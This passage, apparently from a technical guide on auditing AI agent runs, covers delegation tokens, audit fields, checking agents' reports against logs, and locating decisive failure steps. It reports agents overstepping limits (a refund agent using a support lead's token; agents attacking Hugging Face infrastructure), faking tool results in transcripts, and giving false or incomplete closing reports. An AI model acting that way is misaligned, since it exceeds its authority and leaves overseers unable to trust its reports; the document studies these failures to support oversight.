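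The expiry limits when the service may accept the token, not how long the service may take to finish. In R-204, the payment went through 42 seconds after the harness sent the request. If the service had accepted a request at 10:04:50 and paid at 10:05:32, the payment would have come after the expiry but broken no rule. The reviewer should therefore compare the expiry with the time of the access decision.

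RFC 8693 makes the agent's token optional in the exchange. If the agent sends only the support lead's token, the server may issue one that names only the support lead. The standard calls this impersonation, and it leaves the reviewer with the same problem as a borrowed token. A supplier's service can therefore support RFC 8693 and still issue tokens that don't name the agent. The owner should make a test request and check whether the service's record includes the "act" claim.

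The "sub" claim can also mislead, because it doesn't always identify the same party:

- In RFC 8693, a delegated token has the user in "sub" and the agent in "act".
- In Kasselman and colleagues' draft, an access token used on a user's behalf has the user in "sub" and the agent in "client_id".
- Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, also a draft, describe the user as the subject, but their example token has the agent there and the user in a separate list.

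A credential's subject field may properly name the agent when the agent acts on its own behalf. A reviewer should check which convention the issuer follows before deciding whom the field identifies.

### What a second agent obscures

If the refund agent hands the payment to a second agent that specialises in payments, the simplest arrangement is to pass on the token too. The payment service then receives a token that names only the support lead and the refund agent, so its record doesn't show that the second agent was involved.

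According to the minutes of the IETF's July 2026 meeting, Karthik Rampalli said that agents working for a coordinating agent often use its credentials, so every request appears to come from the coordinator. One participant asked how agents could share a credential that required proof of a private key. Another pointed out that OAuth already has ways to prevent sharing. The problem therefore seems to come more from how developers set up their agents than from a lack of suitable standards.

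Under RFC 8693, the second agent can obtain its own token, and the server can place one "act" claim inside another:

```
"sub": "support-lead",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
}
```

The outermost "act" claim identifies the current actor, the payment agent. The "act" claim nested inside it identifies the agent that acted earlier. If there are more agents, the first one to receive the authority is the most deeply nested.

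The chain preserves the names and their order, but not the terms of each delegation. The new token has one scope and one expiry, so the reviewer can't tell from it what the refund agent was allowed to do, when it passed on the task, or what it told the second agent. Under RFC 8693, services must also ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so the payment service wouldn't refuse an €84 refund merely because the refund agent appeared in the chain.

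The lost limits matter when agents have different amounts of authority. If each delegation can only narrow what the next agent may do, the limit at the end of the chain is the smallest one along it:

*L* = min(*l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₙ)

If the refund agent may refund up to €50 and the payment agent up to €500, the payment agent should be able to refund only up to €50 on the refund agent's behalf. A reviewer can't check this from the final token alone. They need a record of each handoff that gives the parties, the time, the limits and the identifiers of the old and new tokens. They also can't assume that authority narrows at every handoff, since one participant in the IETF meeting noted that it doesn't always do so between separate organisations.

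The server that issues the new token should also confirm that the tokens it receives belong to the same task. If it doesn't, the new token could record a delegation that never took place. Sweeney (2026), in *Comments on draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-00*, argued that the first version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft did not fully specify how chains of delegation should work. A reviewer can check a chain by looking for the matching handoff in each agent's log.

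This is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

Reece (2026) argues in another draft, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, that existing tokens suit a single organisation and few handoffs. A full chain also raises a privacy problem because it discloses who took part in the work. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company could replace the chain with an opaque identifier before a request leaves its systems. A reviewer outside the company would then need its help to find out who was involved, so the companies should agree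 in advance on how to ask for it.

### Identifying a credential without storing the secret

The log must identify token L without including the token's text. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash report and uses it for a new transaction, perhaps with a larger amount. They recommend logging the token's identifier or a hash of the token instead.

A token's identifier is easier to work with than its hash because the authorization server can look up when it issued the token and to whom. A hash is useful for tokens that have no identifier. An ordinary hash is safe for a long random token because, unlike a phone number, the token has too many possible values for an attacker to try them all.

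The log should also record a stable name for the credential or account. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials, which reduce the harm from theft but give the reviewer more tokens to follow. If each token lasted five minutes, an agent working for two hours would use 24. Searching for one token's identifier would find only a small part of the run, while searching for the stable name would find all of it. The individual identifiers would still show which token accompanied each request.

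Some tokens are opaque, meaning the service can't read their claims and has to query the authorization server to find out what they allow. A reviewer may not be able to get this information later, because once a token has expired or been revoked, the server may return only that it is inactive. The service should therefore save the response it received when it handled the request.

### Recording the access decision and the approval

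A credential's permissions show what it could do in general. An access decision shows what happened when an agent tried to use it. For the refund run, the payment service's decisions on attempts 3.1 and 4.2 might look like this:

| Field | Attempt 3.1 | Attempt 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund €84, order 5519 | Refund €84, order 5519 |
| Credential | Token A | Token L |
| Decision | Refused | Allowed |
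| Rule applied | Refunds up to €50 | Refunds up to €500 |
| Rule version | 7 | 7 |
| Approval | Not required | Not required |

The payment service applied its rules correctly both times. It allowed the second request because its rules treat anyone using token L as having the support lead's authority. The reviewer can therefore rule out a fault in the service and focus on how the agent got the token.

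A reviewer can use the rule version to check the decision against the rule in force at the time, if the owner keeps every version, as with prompts. Kasselman and colleagues leave the format of access rules to each organisation, but expect owners to keep rules that others can review and to number each version.

The system that makes the decision should record it. In R-204, the payment service made the decision, and the harness received only the outcome. If a gateway checks requests first, there may be two decisions, and the record should include both. A request that the gateway allowed but the payment service refused suggests that their rules no longer match.

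An approval should record who gave it, the exact action, the credential, the time and the expiry. If the support lead had agreed only to "the refund for order 5519", nobody could later tell whether that meant €48 or €84. The approval could also include the request's fingerprint. An approval with fingerprint c41e would cover an €84 refund for this order, and a request for a different amount would need a new approval.

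A click in a chat window may show that a person agreed but not give the agent any authority. Kasselman and colleagues would require the authorization server to turn the agreement into a formal grant. One option is CIBA, a protocol in which the server sends the request to the person's phone for them to allow or deny. The grant then appears in a system that the agent doesn't control. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task, as the refund agent would have.

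"No approval on record" can also mean that the action didn't need approval, that a person ignored the request, or that the harness doesn't record approvals. If the log has separate entries for "not required", "requested" and "denied", an empty field points to a fault in the logging.

### The minimum audit fields in an IETF draft

Kasselman and colleagues list seven kinds of information that audit records should contain at a minimum. Applying this list to attempt 4.2 gives the following result.

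| Minimum field | Entry for attempt 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | None, because token L identified only the support lead |
| User or system that delegated authority, if any | Support lead, but with no record of a delegation |
| Resource or tool | Payment service |
| Action requested and access decision | Refund €84; allowed |
| Time and an identifier linking related events | 10:01:10; q-7731 |
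| Security or risk checks that influenced the decision | None |
| Later remedies or withdrawals of access, with the cause | None during the run |

The first row shows that the list assumes the agent has proved its own identity to the service. If the agent uses a borrowed token instead, the most important field is left empty. An owner could treat that empty field as a warning and search for requests from an agent's machine that don't name an agent.

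The list has no field for the credential, the version of the access rule or a person's approval. With only these seven fields, a reviewer could learn that the payment service had allowed the refund, but not which token or rule had permitted it. The owner should add all three. The draft's own advice on token identifiers and numbered rules supports adding the first two.

The draft words these fields as requirements, but Internet-Drafts are not binding. Its third revision appeared on July 6, 2026. At the July meeting, several participants supported it, while one objected that it confused the definitions of an agent and other software. The IETF group that works on the identity of software services has since adopted the draft from Kasselman and colleagues, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it by September 9.

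Adoption means only that the group has taken on the work; the IETF has not approved it as a standard. The group can change the seven fields, so an owner who puts the list in a contract should take it from the current version of draft-ietf-wimse-aims and describe that document as a draft as well.

### Four types of record in a proposed architecture

Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that nobody should have to trust the agent. In their draft (current version September 7, 2026), the user's software, the agent and each service keep separate records, joined by shared identifiers. A service's record should describe the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. They propose four types of record.

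| Type | What it covers | What R-204 would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, answers and approvals | The customer's message and the closing report |
| Action | What happened at the tool or service | The payment service's entry for €84 |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and with what limits | Nothing |
| Authorization transition | When permissions changed, and why | Nothing |

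The two empty rows would be the main finding of the review. The agent's limit rose from €50 to €500 between steps 3 and 4, yet no record shows anyone passing on authority or extending it. If the system doesn't normally write such records, their absence doesn't show that nobody did so. A reviewer should therefore first check that earlier, properly delegated runs contain them.

Authorization transition records let a reviewer work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment, by starting with the permissions first granted and applying every recorded change up to that moment. Two example records in the draft, which Kühlewind and Birkholz presumably wrote as separate illustrations, show how a reviewer could find an overreach. Both have the same trace identifier. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In the other, at 10:02, the user's approval extends the agent's permission from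 reading the calendar to writing in it. If these were real records, the agent would have changed the calendar two minutes before it had permission.

The example action record has no field for the outcome, the arguments or the token's identifier, so the refused request at step 3 and the paid request at step 4 would look nearly the same. Because the format is unfinished and its field names are only placeholders, an owner would do better to adopt the four types than to copy the examples.

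Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators conspire to falsify the records. The shop could reduce the first risk with a contract that requires the payment company to record the credential and request identifier for every refund.

### NIST's concept paper

NIST raised many of the same problems in a draft concept paper in February 2026 but didn't prescribe a solution. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how organisations should handle delegated authority and connect an agent's identity to a person's. It also asks how agents could log their actions and intentions in a way others can verify, and how to link those actions to a human authorisation.

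The NIST concept paper considers OAuth and several other existing standards for a planned project. NIST accepted comments from February 5 to April 2 and said it would use them to decide the project's scope. NIST intends to produce a practice guide based on working examples that it would build with commercial products. The concept paper contains no audit fields for an owner to adopt, and a supplier can't truthfully claim to comply with it.

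Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents within an organisation, because the organisation has more control over those agents and the systems they use. The first stage leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. A guide with that scope could help the shop give its refund agent a separate identity, but it might not help if a customer's own agent asked for the refund.

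## Checking the agent's own account against the log

The refund agent ended run R-204 by reporting, "The payment service was down. I made no refund." The first sentence left out that the service had answered and refused the agent's first two refund requests. The second was false, because the customer received €84. A reviewer can find both problems by checking each claim in the closing report separately against the other records.

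### Comparing the records claim by claim

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort the claims in agents' reports into actions, non-actions and outcomes. Each type needs different evidence.

- An action claim, such as "I read the order", needs a matching tool call in the execution log. If the action changed something, the service's record should show the change.
- A non-action claim, such as "I did not change the settings", needs a complete log, because one missing entry could make it false. The reviewer should search for the object concerned under every tool and credential.
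- An outcome claim, such as "all tests pass", needs a step in which the agent checked the outcome.

The agent had called the refund tool four times before it reported, "I made no refund." Its statement is therefore about how those calls turned out, though it sounds like a claim that it took no action.

| Claim | Execution log | Payment service's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The payment service was down." | Two requests refused, then six timed out | Paid one of the six and dropped five | Misleading |
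| "I made no refund." | Six requests with unknown outcomes | Paid €84 | False |
| No mention of token L | Token L used in steps 4 and 5 | Token L on the payment | Serious omission |

With only the execution log, the reviewer could have said that the second claim was unsupported, but not that it was false. The model couldn't have known it was false either, because it had received only timeout notices from the last two refund calls. An accurate report would have said that a refund might have gone through, but the agent reported that none had. The owner can address this by having the refund tool return a plain warning after a timeout.

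Reviewers need to check what an agent attempted separately from what took effect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's matching rule accepts an agent's claim that it did not do something only if no log entry involves the object named in the claim. Under that rule, "I made no refund" would fail even if it were true because the service had refused every request.

When the records disagree, the pattern of disagreement suggests where to look next.

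| Closing report | Execution log | Service's record | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims an action | No such call | No change | The agent didn't do it, and the report is a false success |
| Claims an action | Call succeeded | No change | The tool wrongly returned success, the change went to another account, or somebody reversed it |
| Denies an action | Outcome unknown | Change | The agent reported an unknown outcome as a failure |
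| Omits an action | Call succeeded | Change | The report is incomplete, and the agent may have lacked authority |
| Omits an action | No such call | Change under the agent's credential | The log has a gap, or somebody else used the credential |
| Claims an action | Call succeeded | Change | The claim is true, but the action may still have been a mistake |

The service's record is the best evidence of whether something changed, and the execution log is the best evidence of what the model tried and what results it got. The closing report proves only what the agent told the user.

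Text presented as a log may be the agent's own account. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to order food. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

### How much agents leave out

To measure omission, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the 5,115 sessions, out of 5,851, that had both a final report and a log of tool calls. They extracted the claims from each report and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. If a claim named a file or command, a simple text search found the first matching entry. A language model placed most of the others. Omission is the share of actions left without a match:

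omission = 1 − (actions matched to a claim ÷ all actions)

The average was 0.906, so the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions, or about one in eleven.

Much of this follows from how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. The measure matches each claim to only one action, so a four-claim report on 59 actions can cover at most 7% of them, even if one claim, such as "I updated all the tests", describes many actions. The researchers also tried a measure without this limit. They gave a model only the report and had it list the types of action the agent must have taken. On a scale from 0 to 1, its lists scored an average of 0.20 against the real logs.

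A short report is only weak evidence that something went wrong. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher. A reviewer should therefore consider what the report omits rather than how short it is. For example, the refund agent could reasonably leave out that it had read the order, but it should report that it had used somebody else's token.

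Agents' reports are also less reliable about the order of events when the agents have departed from their plans. The further the agents strayed, the more the sequence of actions in their reports resembled the plan instead of the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't take this as evidence of intent, or of false claims about outcomes, but it does give a reviewer reason to check whether a step reported as done was only planned.

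Most of the unsupported claims examined by hand reported an outcome when the log didn't show the action that would have produced it. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log contained only text searches of the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log ended with a status check. Some reports gave exact figures, such as "modified 39 files", that nothing in the log could confirm.

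### When a model checks the claims

An owner with many runs may want a language model to compare the reports with the logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this on 99 claims that the text search couldn't match. The model judged whether the log supported each claim, and a person then judged the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
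| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge accepted 67% of the claims and the person accepted 36%. They agreed on 56% of the claims, which is little better than chance given how often each accepted a claim (Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The judge's rejections were more useful than its approvals. The person agreed with 26 of its 33 rejections but only 29 of its 66 approvals. An owner could use such a judge to flag claims for a person to check, but shouldn't rely on it to decide that a run had no problems. These proportions won't hold for all claims, because the researchers left the easy ones out of the sample and balanced it across the judge's verdicts.

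A third answer, "partly supported", was allowed at first, and 77% of the judgements used it. A reviewer tempted to give that answer should split the claim and judge each part separately. For example, "I refunded the lamp and told the customer" makes one claim about the refund and another about the message.

### Whether a better display helps

People also miss errors when they check an agent's work, and a long log makes checking harder. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, a text account of its actions, and screenshots.

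In the first study, participants used the agent for three set tasks and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. The most common mistake in the aquarium task, made in six attempts, was using an estimate when the agent couldn't find the child's price. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

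The second study tried three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to process.

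In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this display with one based on the original. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers report effect size as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

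| Measure | Original display | New display | Effect size | 95% interval includes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | Yes |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | Yes |
| Time when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | Yes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | No |

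Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new display made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. With so few participants, even the gain in speed is uncertain. The difference in accuracy is 2 judgements out of 48, and the published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Only the rise in confidence among people who had missed an error has an interval that excludes zero.

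This may be partly because the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's account. If the agent wrongly said it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. A review screen built from the agent's text will repeat the agent's errors in the same way.

Two other studies report clearer gains. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which displays a programming agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, such as where an error was or what had caused it. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that separates an agent's activity, timing, files and technical messages. Eight participants looked up facts about two runs, with guidance on where to find them.

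| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | Decide whether the agent's answer is right | 72.9% correct, 233 s | 77.1% correct, 221 s |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Explain an excerpt from a run | 76% correct, 99.7 s | 95% correct, 44.0 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Look up facts about a run | 80% correct, 145 s | 93% correct, 90 s |

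In the VibeTrace and AgentGUI studies, the answers were in the records, and the new displays made them easier to find. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study had to decide whether an answer was true, which could depend on a web page the agent had never opened. The comparison displays also differed. The VibeTrace study used a plain terminal log, while the original Magentic-UI display already had summaries and linked screenshots, which left less room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues caution that their group was small and fairly uniform, and that a score of 50% on the older display affected the accuracy result.

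A good display therefore helps reviewers find a tool call or an error message. In the refund run, it would have helped them find the change of token, but no display of the harness's log could have revealed the €84 payment.

### A reading order for a long log

For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems about how they diagnose failures. The interviewees typically got an overview of the run, then located the failure, then interpreted it in context. One warned against judging an action in isolation, because a later action may make up for a failed one. A VibeTrace user found something similar in a run with three errors. The first, a limit on web searches, did no harm because later searches worked. The other two kept the agent from saving its results, because it had no tool for writing files.

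The user studies suggest two changes to this approach. The reviewer should decide what a correct result would be before a reasonable-looking process can influence the judgement, and should check the outcome early, using evidence outside the log.

1. Write down the correct result and what the agent was allowed to do. For R-204, that is a €48 refund with token A.
2. Check the actual result in the service's record.
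3. Read the fields for the whole run, including the stop reason.
4. List every action that changed something, every refusal and every change of credential. This list is often short. Of the 355,942 actions in the programming sessions, only 1,148, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder with everything in it.
5. Split the closing report into claims and compare each one with the records.
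6. Read the full input and output around each mismatch and each listed action. Look for later steps that repaired an error, and for information that the agent sought but didn't find, like the child's ticket price.
7. Read the agent's written reasoning for those steps.
8. Read a random sample of the remaining steps, because everything so far has directed attention to places where the reviewer expected trouble.

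In R-204, the reviewer would find the overpayment at the second item and the change of token at the fourth. By the time they reached the agent's statement that it had made no refund, they would already have the evidence against it.

The order of the steps doesn't show which one caused the failure. Software can help search for that step, but the reviewer first needs a reliable account of what happened.

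### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

One person can follow this order through a log of a few hundred steps. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left far more material. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers tried to work out what the agents did and why. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

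They worked from two main records:

- The message board, copied from the system that hosted it, contained about 63,000 text messages and 6,000 files.
- About 1,300 transcripts of individual runs contained the agents' actions and unedited written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long.

The researchers could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

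Reading the text messages alone would have taken one person 175 hours, at ten seconds each. The researchers used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the material and pick out passages, which they checked by hand as far as they could. They also traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them. The analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided, and produced well over a thousand pages.

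Several of the researchers' checks would work in a smaller review. To see whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated from this that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed the times and tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

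They also looked for falsified entries. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7%, contained tool calls whose recorded results an agent had deliberately faked. Greenblatt's 2026 summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a command that should have printed one word and then paused, but the transcript showed a different word and no pause. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but their search had missed some known cases, and they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. If an agent controls the machine that runs its commands, a reviewer should check whether each result and its duration fit the command, and rely more on records from other systems.

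The agents that did the analysis made mistakes too. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

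This resembles the leniency of the model judge in the programming study. The researchers had an additional reason for caution here because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found no case in which the model lied during the analysis but wasn't confident it could detect one. An owner who uses a model to read logs should choose a different model from the one under review where possible, and have a person check some of the runs it clears.

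### What written reasoning can show about motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they choose a tool. Unlike the closing report, this text comes before the action, so it can show what the model had considered by then. It can also explain actions that look pointless in a list of tool calls. For example, the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept working after they had found a way to produce answers that would have passed their tests. In their reasoning, they wrote that a checker would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such checker.

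The reasoning also contained strong evidence that agents had recognised the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An owner who finds a sentence like this before a forbidden action can rule out that the agent had no information about the limit, so repeating the instruction more clearly is unlikely to be enough.

It is much harder to establish why the agents went ahead. An analysis agent labelled the motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour, and it could give each one several motives.

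| Motive in the agents' reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the program that scored the tests, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

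When asked to choose one main motive, the analysis agent chose the scoring program for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier runs for about 30%. METR didn't have time to inspect these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want earlier runs to learn about the scoring. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them. The evidence that nearly all the agents wrote about the scoring program is fairly good, but the ranking of motives is tentative.

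Agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks but rarely about hiding from people. Only three to six transcripts showed an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents alerted anyone. The researchers were cautious about drawing conclusions from what the agents didn't write. A search of written reasoning can't find an intention that an agent never wrote down, and this search also depended on a model that might have missed or softened what it read.

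Even a clearly stated reason may not be what produced the action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. Many owners will also have much less reasoning text than the researchers at OpenAI had. Only 11.5% of the programming sessions contained separate reasoning entries, and the median entry was 40 characters long, which suggests they were summaries. The log should include a note on whether its reasoning text is complete or summarised, so that reviewers don't assume the model never wrote a reason just because the log lacks it.

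In R-204, the model wrote "Refund the order total" before it requested €84. This makes a copying error unlikely, but it doesn't explain why the model chose the total over the lamp's price. If its output at step 4 had been "Use the support lead's token", the reviewer could conclude that the model, not the harness, had selected the token. They would still have to check the input to see whether the agent's instructions required approval to use it. To test whether a suspected cause mattered, the owner would need to rerun the step several times with and without it.

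## Finding the step that decided the failure

Run R-204 contains a wrong amount, two refusals, an unauthorised change of token and six timeouts, and a reviewer could blame any of them. The decisive step is the earliest one after which nobody could still expect the run to succeed. To find it, the reviewer has to work out what would have happened if each suspect step had gone right.

| What a reviewer might blame | Event in R-204 | Likely effect of changing only that |
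|---|---|---|
| Last error before the stop | Step 5's requests timed out | None, because the customer already had €84 |
| Clearest breach of authority | Step 4 used the support lead's token | No overpayment, but no refund for the lamp either |
| First error message | The service refused step 2's request | The wrong €84 goes through sooner |
| Choice of amount | The model chose €84 in step 2 | The customer receives €48 |

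The model made its mistake when it chose the order total, before the service refused or dropped anything. The last error is the easiest to find, but an owner who stopped there would probably complain to the payment company about its timeouts. The first error message is also misleading, because the service correctly refused a wrong request. Raising the limit would have removed that message without fixing the mistake.

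*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an anomaly, which looks irregular but didn't contribute to the outcome, from an error, which did. Step 3 of R-204 is an anomaly because the agent repeated a refused request, which delayed the run by a few seconds but changed nothing else.

### The counterfactual test

Researchers usually define the decisive step by a test that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run τ, and write *Z* = 1 for failure and *Z* = 0 for success. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, leave every earlier step as it was, and let the run continue from there. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The decisive step is the earliest one at which this turns failure into success:

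*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The agent made no mistake at step 1 of R-204. It read the right order and received the right prices. At step 2, it should have requested €48 with its own token. That amount was within the €50 limit, and the payment service was still responding, since it refused the €84 request within nine seconds. With the €48 request, the run would probably have succeeded, but the reviewer can't be certain, because the refusal shows only that the service's access check was working.

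Step 3 also passes the test, because a request for €48 could still have worked then. Step 2 is decisive because it came earlier, and nothing in the run suggests that the agent would have gone back to the lamp's price. A reviewer who looked for the moment when the failure could no longer be prevented would pick 10:01:52, when the €84 went out, and would not learn why the amount was wrong.

"Let the run continue" can be read in more than one way. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition adjusts the later actions to be correct. Taken literally, this would let almost every mistake pass the test, since a perfect continuation can rescue almost any run. The earliest mistake would then usually be decisive, however harmless it was. It is more useful to ask what the same agent, with its usual weaknesses, would have done next. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, also ask whether a correct action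 was feasible at that point. An agent that never received the lamp's price could not have requested the right amount, so the reviewer would have to look at an earlier step or at the tool.

Deng and colleagues apply the test to a run in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared on both of two rankings. The team answered five, but the right answer was six.

| Step | What happened | Would a correct action have changed the result? |
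|---|---|---|
| 12 | An agent called WebSurfer retrieved a ranking table | There was no mistake to correct, because the table held the needed entry |
| 16 | An agent called Assistant compared the rankings and left out one film | Yes, a correct reading of the table gives six |
| 19 | The team gave the count as its answer | Yes, but this step came later and repeated step 16's result |

*Demon Slayer* was tenth in the table, and *Wonder Woman 1984* was just below it. Assistant counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten and omitted *Demon Slayer*. Step 16 is therefore decisive, which agrees with the human label for this run. If *Demon Slayer* had been missing from the table, the answer would have been wrong in the same way, but the decisive step would have been step 12. A reviewer can tell these cases apart only by comparing step 16's input with its output.

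### When a later checker misses the mistake

Suppose the shop had a second agent whose job was to check every refund against the price of the returned item before the harness sent the request. If that agent approved €84, a reviewer using the earliest-error rule would still blame the choice of €84, while a reviewer using TraceElephant's labelling rule would blame the second agent, because it should have caught the mistake. Two careful reviewers could reach different answers from the same log, so the owner should choose the rule before the review starts.

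Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, avoid this choice by grading causes. Their system is for fleets of machines under the command of language models, and it treats a required action that nobody took as a possible cause. Each cause receives a grade:

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

Here *X* is a smallest set of actions that would have to change together to prevent the outcome, and *W* is the set of other actions that the calculation keeps as they actually happened. In the example, either a correct amount or an objection from the checker would have prevented the overpayment. For each party, |*X*| is 1 and |*W*| is 0, so both receive the full grade of 1. The grades measure how much the outcome depended on each party and need not add up to 1.

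Du and Chen also require that a party broke a recorded duty before it can be found at fault. The payment service in R-204 met its duty to enforce each token's limit. It had no duty to compare a refund with the price of a lamp, so the decisive step stays the same even though the service accepted €84 on the support lead's token.

### How software looks for the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced automated failure attribution as a research task in 2025, along with the benchmark Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 126 have at most 10 steps and 58 have up to 130. Three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

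The simplest automated method gives the log to a language model, called the judge, and asks it to name the agent and the step responsible for the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the judge in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or searched by repeatedly halving the log. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5% on average), and the right step most often when it read step by step (only 14.2%). On the short runs, a judge that read the whole log at once picked the right step less often than random guessing would.

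A judge can pick the wrong step because the consequences of a mistake are often easier to see than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". In their example, a plausible but wrong tool argument leads to error messages and failed retries, so a method that scores each step separately picks the last retry. In R-204, six timeouts likewise followed one inconspicuous choice of amount.

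Some methods deal with this by linking the steps before they choose one. DeFA, from Deng and colleagues, builds a graph in which an arrow from step 12 to step 16 means step 16 used something step 12 produced. A model marks the steps that may have broken a requirement, traces where each suspected step got its information and how later steps used its result, and then chooses among them. Removing the links between suspected steps from the last stage, while keeping the same steps and evidence, lowered accuracy in identifying the exact step from 52.7% to 40.2%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) instead works backwards from the final result. Its program follows handoffs between agents and distinctive text or numbers that recur across steps, and gives the judge a shorter record to read in a single pass.

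Other methods learn from past runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use failed runs in which nobody has labelled the decisive step. Their method passes each step through an open model and collects the numbers that represent the step inside it. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the recurring patterns mainly describe ordinary work, and a step that fits selected patterns poorly gets a high error score *S*. The method then adds evidence from later steps:

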